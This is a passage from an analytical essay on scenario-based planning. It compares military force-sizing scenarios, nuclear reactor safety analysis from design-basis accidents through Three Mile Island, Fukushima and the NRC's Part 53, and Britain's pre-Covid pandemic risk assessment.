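The purchases were useful in a war that the main scenario didn't describe. But this is one success, recalled by a supporter of the method, and it is weak evidence of how often flexible forces go unused. It also didn't come from Davis's formal method. Nobody made a detailed comparison at the time, and he thinks one might have done harm, because opponents could have used computer models to claim that moving two or three divisions away from Europe would lose a war there.

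### Britain, the United States and South Korea

The review by Neill and colleagues for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, shows that three countries limit the number of scenarios in different ways.

| Country | Number of scenarios | How planners organise them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A target of 12 to 15 | Five or six are set 3 to 10 years ahead and the rest further ahead, with updates every two years |
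| Britain | More than 30 | "Core" scenarios can justify forces, while the others can only test whether forces have wider uses |
| South Korea | 54 | Planners concentrate on 24, which have 171 more specific scenarios beneath them |

Britain's arrangement deals with part of the stopping problem. Planners set the requirement from a limited group of scenarios and can use the rest to find weaknesses without automatically increasing the requirement. The policy office approves the mix of scenarios for any significant study, and finance officials check that it suits the question.

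South Korea's defence research institute rated its scenarios by probability, impact, relevance and importance to set priorities, but Neill and colleagues found no evidence of how it made these judgements or whether it used intelligence. Ratings that can't be traced to evidence do little to protect planners against an unlikely scenario. All the scenarios the institute had developed were about fighting wars, although its list of threats included peace operations overseas.

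The review recommends a few well-written scenarios. It argues that no government could analyse as many scenarios as South Korea had, and that a long list makes it easier for each service to find one that favours the equipment it wants. It suggests starting from a baseline, such as a North Korean invasion without warning, and recording permitted variations, such as China supplying satellite images.

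This advice conflicts with Davis less than it seems to. Neill and colleagues count documents that officials must write, approve and update, while Davis's thousands of cases can all be variations on one document. A service could still cheat by choosing a convenient range, so his approach needs the same outside checks.

The review is weaker evidence on whether any of these systems leads to better forces. Its standard of best practice comes largely from Britain and the United States, so both countries score well, and it doesn't compare their forecasts or purchases with later events. In 2016 it called the American process highly responsive, but two years later the Pentagon had no current version of its most detailed product for any threat.

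*Open Scenario Study, Phase I* (Dechant, Thomason and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study by the same institute, found that many organisations were already working outside the official process. It surveyed the Pentagon and its partners about "open", or unclassified, scenarios. The organisations spent more than $80 million a year on developing scenarios, including $30 million on unclassified ones, and often duplicated each other's work. People used unclassified scenarios because they were easier to handle, colleagues lacked security clearances, and the data in classified scenarios seemed inflexible. Over 60% said the classified products met their needs for classified scenarios, though some wanted a wider range of challenges.

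These answers suggest that when an official scenario is hard to obtain or alter, people write their own, and their results become difficult to compare. The answers don't show a preference for simpler scenarios, because an unclassified scenario can still be long and detailed.

### The return to one war: Taiwan

In recent years American planners have again concentrated on a single case, a large Chinese invasion of Taiwan by sea. Lee (2025), who directs a research programme at RAND, writes in *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* that they focus on it because the danger is serious and could be close, and because a force able to win such a demanding scenario should be able to handle anything easier. She agrees that the Pentagon should buy weapons designed to stop such an invasion, but she objects to letting that scenario dominate everything else.

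The invasion works as a bounding case only if other wars need less of the same things. It is supposed to be short and decisive, with missile attacks followed by landings, so planning for it favours aircraft, ships and missiles that can fight at once. A long war would also need factories to replace what the forces used up. *The Next National Defense Strategy* (Hoffman, 2025) cites war games in which the United States would probably run out of critical precision weapons in less than a week. That shortage might be survivable in a week-long war, but not in one that lasted a year.

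Lee adds that Chinese attacks on American ports could keep reinforcements from leaving, which traditional scenarios often overlook. If American planners concentrate on one war, China can concentrate on it too. The scenario also becomes less reliable the further ahead planners look, which matters for submarines and other equipment that takes many years to build.

Lee recommends adding capabilities-based planning, critics who attack a plan from the enemy's point of view, and long-term comparisons of the two countries' forces. She doesn't claim that these methods are immune to the services' interests. She was one of five RAND researchers who published nine less likely scenarios for a war with China in 2025, set in places from the Indian Ocean to the space between the Earth and the Moon. In her summary, the scenarios showed that even improbable wars can hold useful lessons, especially about industrial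 capacity and supplies.

Equipment that is useful in all nine wars could be worth buying even if each war is too unlikely to justify it alone, so planners shouldn't apply a probability cut-off to each war separately. However, the RAND team set out to write about protracted wars, so it is unsurprising that their scenarios showed a need for factories and supplies. The agreement between the scenarios shows what a long war would require, but not that one is likely.

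### Two wars at once in the 2026 strategy

The Trump administration published a new National Defense Strategy on 23 January 2026. It puts defending the American homeland first and deterring China second, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The strategy never mentions Taiwan, which surprised CSIS because the administration's National Security Strategy, released a month earlier, had been emphatic about defending the island. In March 2025, classified guidance had reportedly called a Chinese seizure of Taiwan the Pentagon's "sole pacing scenario", to be prevented while also defending the homeland. The public strategy contains almost no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether planners still size the force for an invasion of Taiwan.

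The strategy warns of a growing risk of the United States being drawn into major wars in several regions at once. According to CSIS, it keeps planning for two conflicts but assigns the second to allies. European countries are to manage Russia with American support. South Korea and Japan are to be mainly responsible for North Korea, while the United States concentrates on missiles that could reach its territory.

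This reduces the American requirement without making a second war any less likely. The plan now depends on how much the allies can do, one of the conditions Davis would vary. To show that they can do enough, the strategy compares the economies of the other NATO members with Russia's and finds them 13 times as large. A large economy can pay for an army, but it takes years to recruit, train and equip one. If Russia attacked before Europe had done so, the United States would have to send forces it had planned to use elsewhere or leave its allies with too few.

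Putting a mission first also doesn't show how large a force it needs. CSIS estimates that homeland missions have used less than 1% of American military personnel, despite the president's emphasis on them, and concludes that they don't appear to determine the size of the force.

### Sizing forces by mission

Hoffman, a former senior Pentagon official, proposed a different basis seven months before the strategy appeared. He would stop using the number of simultaneous wars as the main measure and size forces for six missions, in this order:

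1. Defend the homeland.
2. Deter aggression in Asia, together with allies.
3. Maintain a modern nuclear deterrent.
4. Carry out unconventional missions, including counterterrorism.
5. Deter aggression in Europe, together with allies.
6. Improve security in space.

His main reason is that counting wars hides other demands on the budget. The Congressional Budget Office expects nuclear forces alone to cost $756 billion from 2023 to 2032. If Congress won't pay for a two-war force, he argues, the likely result is a large force with only 70% of the people and 70% of the modern equipment it needs. Under his order, money could move from the nuclear forces to missile defence, and planners would reconsider whether the country can afford to modernise its bombers, land-based missiles and submarines all at once.

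Hoffman also doubts that enemies usually exploit an American war elsewhere. The Soviet Union didn't attack Western Europe while the United States was fighting in Korea and Vietnam, and neither Russia nor China made a sudden move during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq until Russia seized Crimea in 2014. But this history doesn't settle the matter, because Troxell could reply that the forces held back for a second war deterred one.

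The list puts missions in order but gives no quantities. Defending the homeland against missiles could absorb almost any budget, so planners would still need to decide how many missiles to expect, and of what kind. Hoffman accepts that planners still need some scenarios. He wants one for a long war in the Indo-Pacific and another for a war involving NATO, partly because a force built only for Taiwan would lean towards ships and aircraft and might lack the tanks and other equipment for a land war.

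Like the 2026 strategy, he puts the homeland first and wants European allies to contribute more, but he would still size American forces partly for a war in Europe. He estimates that Russia will need five to seven years to rebuild its army, and he ranks Europe low on the assumption that NATO keeps strengthening its defences in the meantime. Planners can check that assumption each year by comparing the forces Europe has added with those Russia has rebuilt.

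## What did nuclear safety learn from rating accident sequences?

Military planners have mostly left probabilities out of their scenarios, but nuclear regulators have assessed reactors both with and without them. They first named a few severe accidents that every reactor had to survive, and later estimated how often thousands of different accidents would happen. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima then exposed gaps in both methods.

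### Design-basis accidents

A design-basis accident is one that regulations require a reactor to survive without exposing the public to more than a set dose of radiation. For the water-cooled reactors that American companies built in the 1960s and 1970s, the standard case was the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. After such a break, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat even once the nuclear reaction has stopped, so emergency pumps have to refill the reactor with water to keep the fuel from melting.

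Engineers had to show that the pumps would do this under pessimistic assumptions. They assumed the plant had lost its outside electricity and the most important single piece of safety equipment had failed. They didn't have to say how often such a pipe would break. This made the rule fairly easy to check, since nobody had to agree on the probability of something that had never happened.

The large break was a bounding case, meant to cover less severe breaks, but a small break can need equipment that a large one does not. Engineers also could not use the method to tell whether a plant would gain more from stronger pumps or from better-trained operators.

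### How an event tree works

Probabilistic safety analysis, which Americans call probabilistic risk assessment, is the nuclear industry's version of a risk model. Its main tool is the event tree, a diagram that starts with one fault and branches wherever a safety measure can either work or fail. Here is a small one with invented figures:

1. A small leak in the cooling system starts about once in 100 years, which makes 10,000 leaks in a million years of operation.
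2. The emergency pumps start in 99% of cases.
3. If the pumps start, the operators leave them running in 98% of cases. In the other 2% they misread their instruments and switch the pumps off.
4. If the core melts, the containment building around the reactor holds in 90% of cases.

Multiplying along each branch gives a frequency for every end state.

| Pumps | Operators | Containment | End state | Times per million years |
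|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Leave them running | Not needed | No melting | 9,702 |
| Start | Switch them off | Holds | Core melts, little radiation escapes | 178 |
| Start | Switch them off | Fails | Core melts, much radiation escapes | 20 |
| Fail | Can't help | Holds | Core melts, little radiation escapes | 90 |
| Fail | Can't help | Fails | Core melts, much radiation escapes | 10 |

The core melts 298 times in a million years, or about once in 3,400 years. Operators cause two-thirds of these accidents, so better instruments might prevent more of them than better pumps would. If a large pipe break is 100 times rarer than a small leak and the other figures stay the same, it adds only about 3 core melts per million years, so a regulator who considered only the large break would be addressing about 1% of core melts.

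The 1% failure rate for the pumps would come from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose the plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each independently fails to start one time in 20. Both then fail together one time in 400, or 0.25%. But if they also share a power supply that fails 0.75% of the time, the total is about 1%. Engineers call the loss of both pumps through the shared supply a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooked it would calculate a risk four times too low. Adding a third pump on the same supply would reduce the total only to about 0.76%.

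### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, estimated an upper limit for the harm from a large accident. According to *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability of such an accident. By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that engineers could apply to reactors. Thomas Wellock, a government historian, writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that some Atomic Energy Commission officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

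Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time it was complete, a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over regulation, and the NRC published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Rasmussen's team used event trees to define thousands of accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They then used 140,000 combinations of possible radiation releases, weather records and census data to estimate the harm to people living nearby.

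| Accident | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| The core melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| At least 10 people die soon afterwards | 1 in 3 million |
| At least 100 die soon afterwards | 1 in 10 million |
| At least 1,000 die soon afterwards | 1 in 100 million |

On these figures, only about one core melt in 150 would kill ten or more people within about a year. The team's summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers. It put the chance of 1,000 early deaths at one in a million a year, the same as for a meteorite hitting a populated area.

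That comparison left out later deaths from cancer. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the team's estimates imply fewer than 10 early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades. The cancer estimates were in a separate table, so the NRC's staff and the public could easily miss them.

The analysis also had a more practical use. In one of the two reactor types the team examined, the largest contribution to the risk of melting came from a problem with a check valve, which is meant to let water flow in only one direction. Operators of the affected reactors had dealt with the problem by 1978. Justifying the repair didn't require a more accurate estimate of the total risk.

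#### The 1978 review

Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Its members called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study "greatly understated" its margin of error, which Rasmussen's team had put at a factor of five either way.

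The reviewers found some errors that would understate the risk and others that would overstate it. The team had too little data on some equipment, had dealt poorly with common-cause failures and had sometimes used the wrong statistical methods. The reviewers also doubted the claim that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. On the other hand, the team had given operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and had kept many of the regulators' pessimistic assumptions.

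Lewis and colleagues therefore trusted the ranking of accidents more than the total. This is sensible because if every estimate is ten times too low, the total is wrong but the ranking is still right. The ranking is less reliable when the errors differ between accidents, as they would if the analysts knew much more about pumps than about earthquakes.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed with the reviewers about the numbers. It concluded that the estimates were most likely too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

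### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They concluded from other instruments that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

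No large pipe had broken. The accident followed the branch of the event tree above where the pumps start, the operators switch them off and the containment holds. Wellock credits the Reactor Safety Study with identifying small losses of coolant and operator error as important causes of a melted core. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave too little attention to small leaks, human error and "transients", which are disturbances that force a reactor to shut down.

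The success was limited. Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors of other designs, so they identified a type of accident but not this particular plant. Regulators had also paid some attention to small leaks, requiring calculations for breaks of different sizes. But they had concentrated on whether the equipment was powerful enough, and much less on what confused operators might do with it.

Event trees can show which warnings deserve attention, but people still have to act on them. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also given warning of the Three Mile Island accident, without any need for probabilities. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open there, and operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to give operators clearer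 instructions, but these hadn't reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

The accident was unlikely under the study's estimate of the total core-melt rate. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, American utilities had about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest reactors. If a core melts once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in 300 reactor-years is 1.5%. At the top of the study's range, one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, the chance is about 7%. One accident can't prove that the estimate was too low, but it supports the reviewers' view that the range was too narrow.

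By 1982, according to Wellock, the NRC's chairman considered probabilistic analysis important for licensing, new designs, and choosing what to research and inspect. As well as operators who fail to act, analysts tried to account for those who do the wrong thing. The Swiss nuclear regulator's *Probabilistic Safety Analysis (PSA)* (ENSI, 2019) requires a search for such "errors of commission". It asks for a qualitative discussion of the consequences and possible remedies, and doesn't require a probability for each error.

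### Fukushima

The rated sequences had included the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but the probability studies for Fukushima Daiichi, on the coast of Japan, had left out the kind that happened there. The plant's owner, Tepco, had revised its assumptions about tsunamis several times, as the table shows.

| Height | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed in the original design | 3.1 |
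| Tepco's revised assumption, 2002 | 5.7 |
| Tepco's revised assumption, 2009 | 6.1 |
| Ground around reactors 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Highest level in a trial calculation by Tepco, 2008 | 15.7 |
| Flood on 11 March 2011 | About 14 to 15 |

The original figure came from the highest water recorded at a nearby port, after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. A few decades of measurements are a poor basis for estimating waves that come once in many centuries. The 2011 earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and the emergency generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, at reactors 1 to 4, the sea flooded the generators or the switchboards that connected them. The three reactors that had been running lost their cooling, and their cores melted.

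Japanese operators had carried out probabilistic studies, but these dealt mainly with faults inside the plant, and regulators did not require them to include tsunamis. Analysts can treat two generators as nearly independent when an event tree starts with a broken pipe, but not when it starts with a flood and both generators stand in basements near the sea. Lewis and colleagues had criticised the poor treatment of common causes in 1978, and the same weakness remained in 2011.

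In 2002 a Japanese government body estimated a 20% chance that a large tsunami-producing earthquake would occur within 30 years somewhere along a long stretch of the trench off the Pacific coast. Tepco based its 15.7-metre calculation on such an earthquake, but asked an engineering society to study the question further before building any new defences. A 2006 study by Tepco engineers implied, on its more cautious assumptions, about a 10% chance in 50 years, or roughly 0.2% a year, of a wave higher than 6 metres.

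A 6-metre wave wouldn't have reached the reactor buildings, so the 0.2% isn't the chance of the disaster. But if a flood above 10 metres had a chance of only 1 in 10,000 a year and would almost certainly melt a core, the risk of a core melt from tsunamis alone would have been twice what the Reactor Safety Study had estimated from all causes. Even a rough estimate of the chance of such a flood, put at the start of an event tree, would have been a strong reason to move a generator uphill.

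Fukushima is therefore better evidence against leaving a hazard out of the analysis than against using probabilities. It is also evidence against relying on a total when nobody knows what it omits. Rasmussen's team had admitted they couldn't prove their list was complete, but thought it unlikely they had missed anything that would change the result much.

A more conservative design basis could have prevented the Fukushima Daiichi accident without anyone estimating probabilities. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a tsunami about 13 metres high, but its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

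Japan created a new regulator in 2012, and its 2013 rules required plants to reassess the largest tsunami they might face, protect important equipment against flooding, and prepare for accidents beyond the design basis. In the United States, the NRC told operators to reassess floods and earthquakes, and ordered them to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel if the installed equipment failed. Operators don't need to predict what will cause the failure to benefit from the portable equipment, as long as the same event can't destroy it too.

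### The design basis threat

ENSI excludes war, terrorism and sabotage from its probabilistic analysis and describes this as international practice. Regulators address sabotage with a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to stop. The United States has had one in its regulations since 1979.

The current American version is in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. The attackers have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to destroy. They carry explosives and silenced automatic weapons, and may come by land or water, in one group or several. Someone inside the plant may give them information, disable alarms or join the fighting. Operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks.

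This describes in detail what attackers can do, but not who they are or why they attack. Leaving out the motive avoids its persuasive effect, and mock attackers can try many different plans against the same plant. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret.

The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which revised the rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001, explains how officials chose the size of the attacking group. They analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones. They then considered terrorists' training manuals and the few known attacks on protected sites. Such evidence can show how many people usually take part in an attack, but not how likely an attack on a nuclear plant is.

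The number of attackers a plant should be able to resist depended partly on how officials counted the 11 September hijackings. Some members of the public wanted plants to be able to resist 19 attackers, the number of hijackers that day. The NRC replied that one government report treated the hijackings as four separate but coordinated events, while the FBI treated them as a single act by four teams. There were about five attackers per event if the hijackings are counted as four events, or 19 if they are counted as one.

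The NRC does not publish a probability of attack. Too few attacks on nuclear plants have occurred to estimate their frequency, and attackers can adapt to the defences they find. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 2006, the agency argued that nobody could quantify the risk of terrorism at a planned spent-fuel store in California. The court held that this did not excuse the agency from considering an attack in its environmental review.

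Without a probability, officials need another way to decide which attacks to include in the design basis threat. The NRC considers tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and asks what a private security force can reasonably defend against. It says it does not intend to cover the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. The most disputed omission, air attack, was left out on the second test because stopping a plane would take military weapons. Of 919 public comments, about 820 asked for steel shields or similar barriers against aircraft.

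A threat may therefore fall outside the rule because someone else is responsible for stopping it, even if it is quite likely. The NRC relied on the armed forces and airport security to prevent an air attack, and ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from one. Outsiders can judge that division of responsibility, but not whether the rule assumes enough attackers, because the number is secret. Critics have long wanted the rule to assume a larger and better-armed attacking force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

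### How current rules combine the two methods

Today's regulators keep the design basis and use probabilities to find what it misses. The Swiss regulator, ENSI, usually lets operators leave a group of internal faults out of their models if it would start less than once in 100 million years and wouldn't directly melt the core. They can also leave out some outside hazards, such as hail or forest fires, if these would melt a core less than once in a billion years. But they must always model earthquakes, extreme winds, tornadoes, floods and aircraft crashes, and check which hazards could occur together.

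Nobody can confirm such numbers from experience, because the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old. Analysts get them by multiplying many estimates, and can conclude little more from them than that other accidents matter far more. ENSI therefore limits how far multiplying can lower the result. Analysts can't put the chance of an error by the control-room shift below 1 in 100,000, however good its training, or below 1 in 200 for an action that needs the emergency response team.

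ENSI also guards against overlooking a risk because it has been split into several scenarios. Operators may drop individual fire scenarios only if all the dropped scenarios together would melt a core less than once in 100 million years.

American rules have changed more slowly. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) recounts that the NRC began exploring wider use of risk assessment in licensing in the mid-2000s, but that its two main sets of rules, Parts 50 and 52, remained prescriptive and centred on water-cooled reactors. A large-pipe break makes little sense as the standard accident for a reactor that doesn't use water under high pressure.

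In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a third option for reactors of any type, though companies can still choose the older rules. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that risk assessment mainly supplements the older rules but is central to Part 53, where it affects emergency planning, security planning and which equipment counts as important to safety.

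Part 53 still includes design-basis accidents. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) gives the limit for these as 25 rem of radiation over two hours at the edge of the site, about 80 years' worth of natural radiation for an average American. For other accidents, applicants must meet risk-based goals, and they propose both the goals and the measures of risk themselves. This suits unfamiliar designs but could let a company choose a measure that makes its reactor look good. How well the approach works will depend largely on how closely the NRC checks those choices, particularly for new reactors with little operating history.

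In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The NRC (2026) responded on 1 July 2026 by proposing further changes to its rules for almost every stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning. Power Magazine counts 17 measures in the package, which would allow more use of risk-based alternatives to the older prescriptive requirements.

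A week earlier, the NRC had proposed replacing many fixed security requirements with standards for performance against what it calls "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that this would let owners dramatically weaken their protection to save money. Performance standards can work well when everyone knows what a plant has to withstand, because owners can then look for the cheapest way to meet them. But "credible", like "plausible", doesn't specify how strong an attack to prepare for, so the standard still depends on the attackers that the design basis threat describes.

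## How do governments set requirements for civil emergencies?

A government preparing for civil emergencies has to weigh floods against power cuts and epidemics, then tell hospitals and councils what to be ready for. Britain bases this work on a classified national risk assessment, which gives each risk a short scenario and a likelihood score. The influenza scenario shaped most of the preparations Britain had made by the time Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

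### From a risk to a planning assumption

Hargreaves (2023), in *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves*, describes the method that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, used in 2016 and 2019:

1. Each department lists the emergencies in its field that could credibly happen within the assessment period and do serious harm.
2. For each one, it writes a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst version that experts can reasonably expect on current evidence. This is neither a prediction nor the most likely version.
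3. It scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on measures such as deaths and economic damage, scores the likelihood from 0 to 5, and states how confident it is in both.
4. The Cabinet Office plots all the risks on a five-by-five matrix.
5. Officials take each consequence in turn, such as deaths or disruption to transport, and find the risk that would cause the most of it. They base a planning assumption on this "driver risk" and send it to national and local responders.

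The last step uses each driver risk as a bounding case for one consequence, much as the US Navy used a different scenario for each part of its fleet. A council that can handle the deaths from an influenza pandemic can presumably handle those from a heatwave, so it doesn't need a separate plan for heatwave deaths.

Officials also excluded risks below a probability cut-off, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19 that Hallett chairs. In 2014 and 2016 the cut-off was a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2019 it was a 1 in 100,000 chance over one to two years.

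### What the likelihood score refers to

Hargreaves defines the score as the likelihood of "the risk occurring" within the assessment period, which was two years in 2019. For influenza, that could mean the chance of any pandemic or the chance of one as bad as the reasonable worst case, which are very different probabilities.

The chance of a pandemic can easily be confused with the chance of the reasonable worst case. In a briefing, officials told Matt Hancock, who became Health Secretary in July 2018, that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, because three had occurred in the 20th century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% covers every pandemic, including mild ones. The deadliest of the three, in 1918, killed about 228,000 people in Britain, equivalent to perhaps 350,000 in today's larger population.

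If one pandemic in ten were as bad as the worst case, the chance of such a disaster would be 0.3% a year. A minister who took the briefing to mean a 3% chance of 750,000 deaths would then overstate the risk tenfold. Hulin found the same error in railway planning. The public version of the assessment was clearer about severity, and in 2017 it gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths.

The length of the period also affects the score. A steady 3% chance a year is about 6% over two years and 14% over five. In 2022 the Cabinet Office extended the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, so some risks could move up the scale without becoming more common.

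### One scenario for influenza and one for everything else

Before Covid-19, the assessments contained only two reasonable worst cases for infectious disease in people.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | New infectious disease: deaths | New infectious disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
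| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza figures are based on the assumptions that half the population falls ill and that 2.5% of those people die. The figures for a new disease are based on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that killed a large share of the people it infected but that health officials around the world contained. In 2019 both risks scored 3 out of 5 for likelihood, but influenza scored 5 for impact and the new disease scored 3.

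These impact scores weren't comparable because the influenza scenario assumed that countermeasures didn't work, while the 2019 scenario for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Influenza would therefore have looked far worse even if the two diseases had been equally dangerous.

The low figure for new diseases also looked more certain than the evidence justified. In 2013 the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens said such an outbreak was likely, but warned that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. The Department of Health still based the scenario on SARS alone, which Hallett calls a significant error.

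### What Britain bought and rehearsed

The government stockpiled antiviral drugs and arranged to buy influenza vaccine for the whole population once a pandemic began. The scenario alone didn't determine the size of the stockpile. From 2009, officials assumed that up to half the population might fall ill, but according to Hargreaves, the government held enough antivirals to treat up to 25% of the population in 2008, 80% in 2010 and 50% in 2012.

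The scenario implied a requirement for hospital capacity that nobody tried to meet. The 2011 assessment assumed that at least 10% of the population would fall ill in each of the two worst weeks, that 4% of them would need hospital care, and that a quarter of those would need critical care. In a country of 63 million people, that is about 63,000 new critical care patients a week. England had only about 4,000 critical care beds for adults in early 2020. The government's 2011 pandemic strategy accepted that critical care might be overwhelmed.

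The requirement for handling deaths was more definite, although lower than the worst case. Officials told local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 extra deaths across the country over 15 weeks, or about 3,000 in an area with 700,000 people. A council could use that figure to calculate how many mortuary places and burials it would need.

The main rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, took place over three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people. They practised for an influenza pandemic close to the worst case, concentrating on excess deaths, staff absence and demand for treatment. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, even though this was the scenario it had chosen to prepare for. The work that followed included a draft law that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But planning for a possible no-deal exit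 from the European Union took staff away from other parts of the programme, and the board in charge did not meet again until November 2019.

In February 2016 health officials had also held a smaller exercise, Alice, on a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. They tested contact tracing and quarantine, and agreed to write a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. Their conclusions went into planning for dangerous but limited outbreaks, which was separate from pandemic planning.

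### What Covid-19 required

Covid-19 caused far fewer deaths than the influenza scenario but needed things that the scenario left out.

| | Influenza scenario | New-disease scenario | Covid-19 in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | More than 200,000 by mid-2022 |
| Contact tracing | Not expected to contain the disease | Enough for about 2,000 cases | Nationwide |
| Legal order to stay at home | Not planned | Not planned | From 23 March 2020 |

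If planners had taken the higher figure for each resource from the two scenarios, they would have had enough mortuaries for influenza but only enough contact tracing for SARS. The planning figure in the 2013 assessment was 100 contacts for each confirmed case, so 2,000 cases would mean tracing 200,000 people over the whole outbreak. On many days in April 2020, Britain confirmed roughly 5,000 cases, which at the same ratio would have meant half a million contacts a day.

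A disease that nobody can contain requires the most hospital beds and burials, but it is no reason to build a contact tracing system. No scenario described a disease that spreads widely but responds to tracing, which would require the most tracers.

Auditors found similar gaps in equipment and plans. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in 2020 that the influenza stockpile lacked some of the protective equipment needed against a coronavirus, such as gowns. In 2021 it reported that the government had no detailed plans for supporting jobs or for coping with mass disruption to schools.

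### Which part of the method failed?

In her summary, Hallett writes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic", but in her detailed findings she accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that it was rational to include both scenarios. Both described something that could happen. The mistake was to leave out a new virus that could spread as widely as influenza. She argues that officials could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic after SARS and MERS, so Covid-19 was not a "black swan".

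The problem was therefore that the event classes were too narrow, not the screening cut-off. Even if officials had expected a coronavirus pandemic only once in 200 years, the chance over two years would have been about 1%, or 1,000 times the 2019 cut-off. The risk would have passed the screening if anyone had listed it as a separate scenario.

Officials also treated the influenza scenario as if it stood for every pandemic. They described the 2011 strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything" and said it could be adapted to diseases such as SARS. The government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Assessments from 2008 to 2019 referred to a separate national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for this plan, received only two interim plans belonging to public health agencies, and is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

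Her other main criticism is that officials planned for the consequences of a pandemic without asking how to prevent them. Hancock told the inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than choosing influenza over a coronavirus. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, agreed that officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but he thought they also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

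Whitty's position is sensible, because planners need an estimate of what would happen without countermeasures to work out how much the countermeasures would help. British planners went wrong by treating the estimate as the outcome they had to manage, so they never worked out what a large testing and tracing system would cost or how many of the 820,000 deaths it might prevent.

They also hadn't assessed the harm a response might do. British output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. The 2011 strategy didn't mention suppressing the disease, so nobody had weighed such losses against the lives a lockdown might save.

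#### Was likelihood the problem?

Hallett wants officials to give likelihood less weight, because they should plan for unlikely events too. She follows the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessment in 2021 and advised that likelihood shouldn't be the main basis for setting priorities, since it is hard to estimate confidently for every risk. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the inquiry that a very unlikely event can still have a huge impact if it occurs.

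This conclusion doesn't follow from what went wrong. Influenza and the new disease had the same likelihood score in 2019, so likelihood can't explain why influenza ranked higher. A rough likelihood estimate for the whole class of new viruses able to cause a pandemic would have strengthened the case for preparing. Letwin's argument also applies to any imaginable disaster, and a government can't afford to prepare for all of them.

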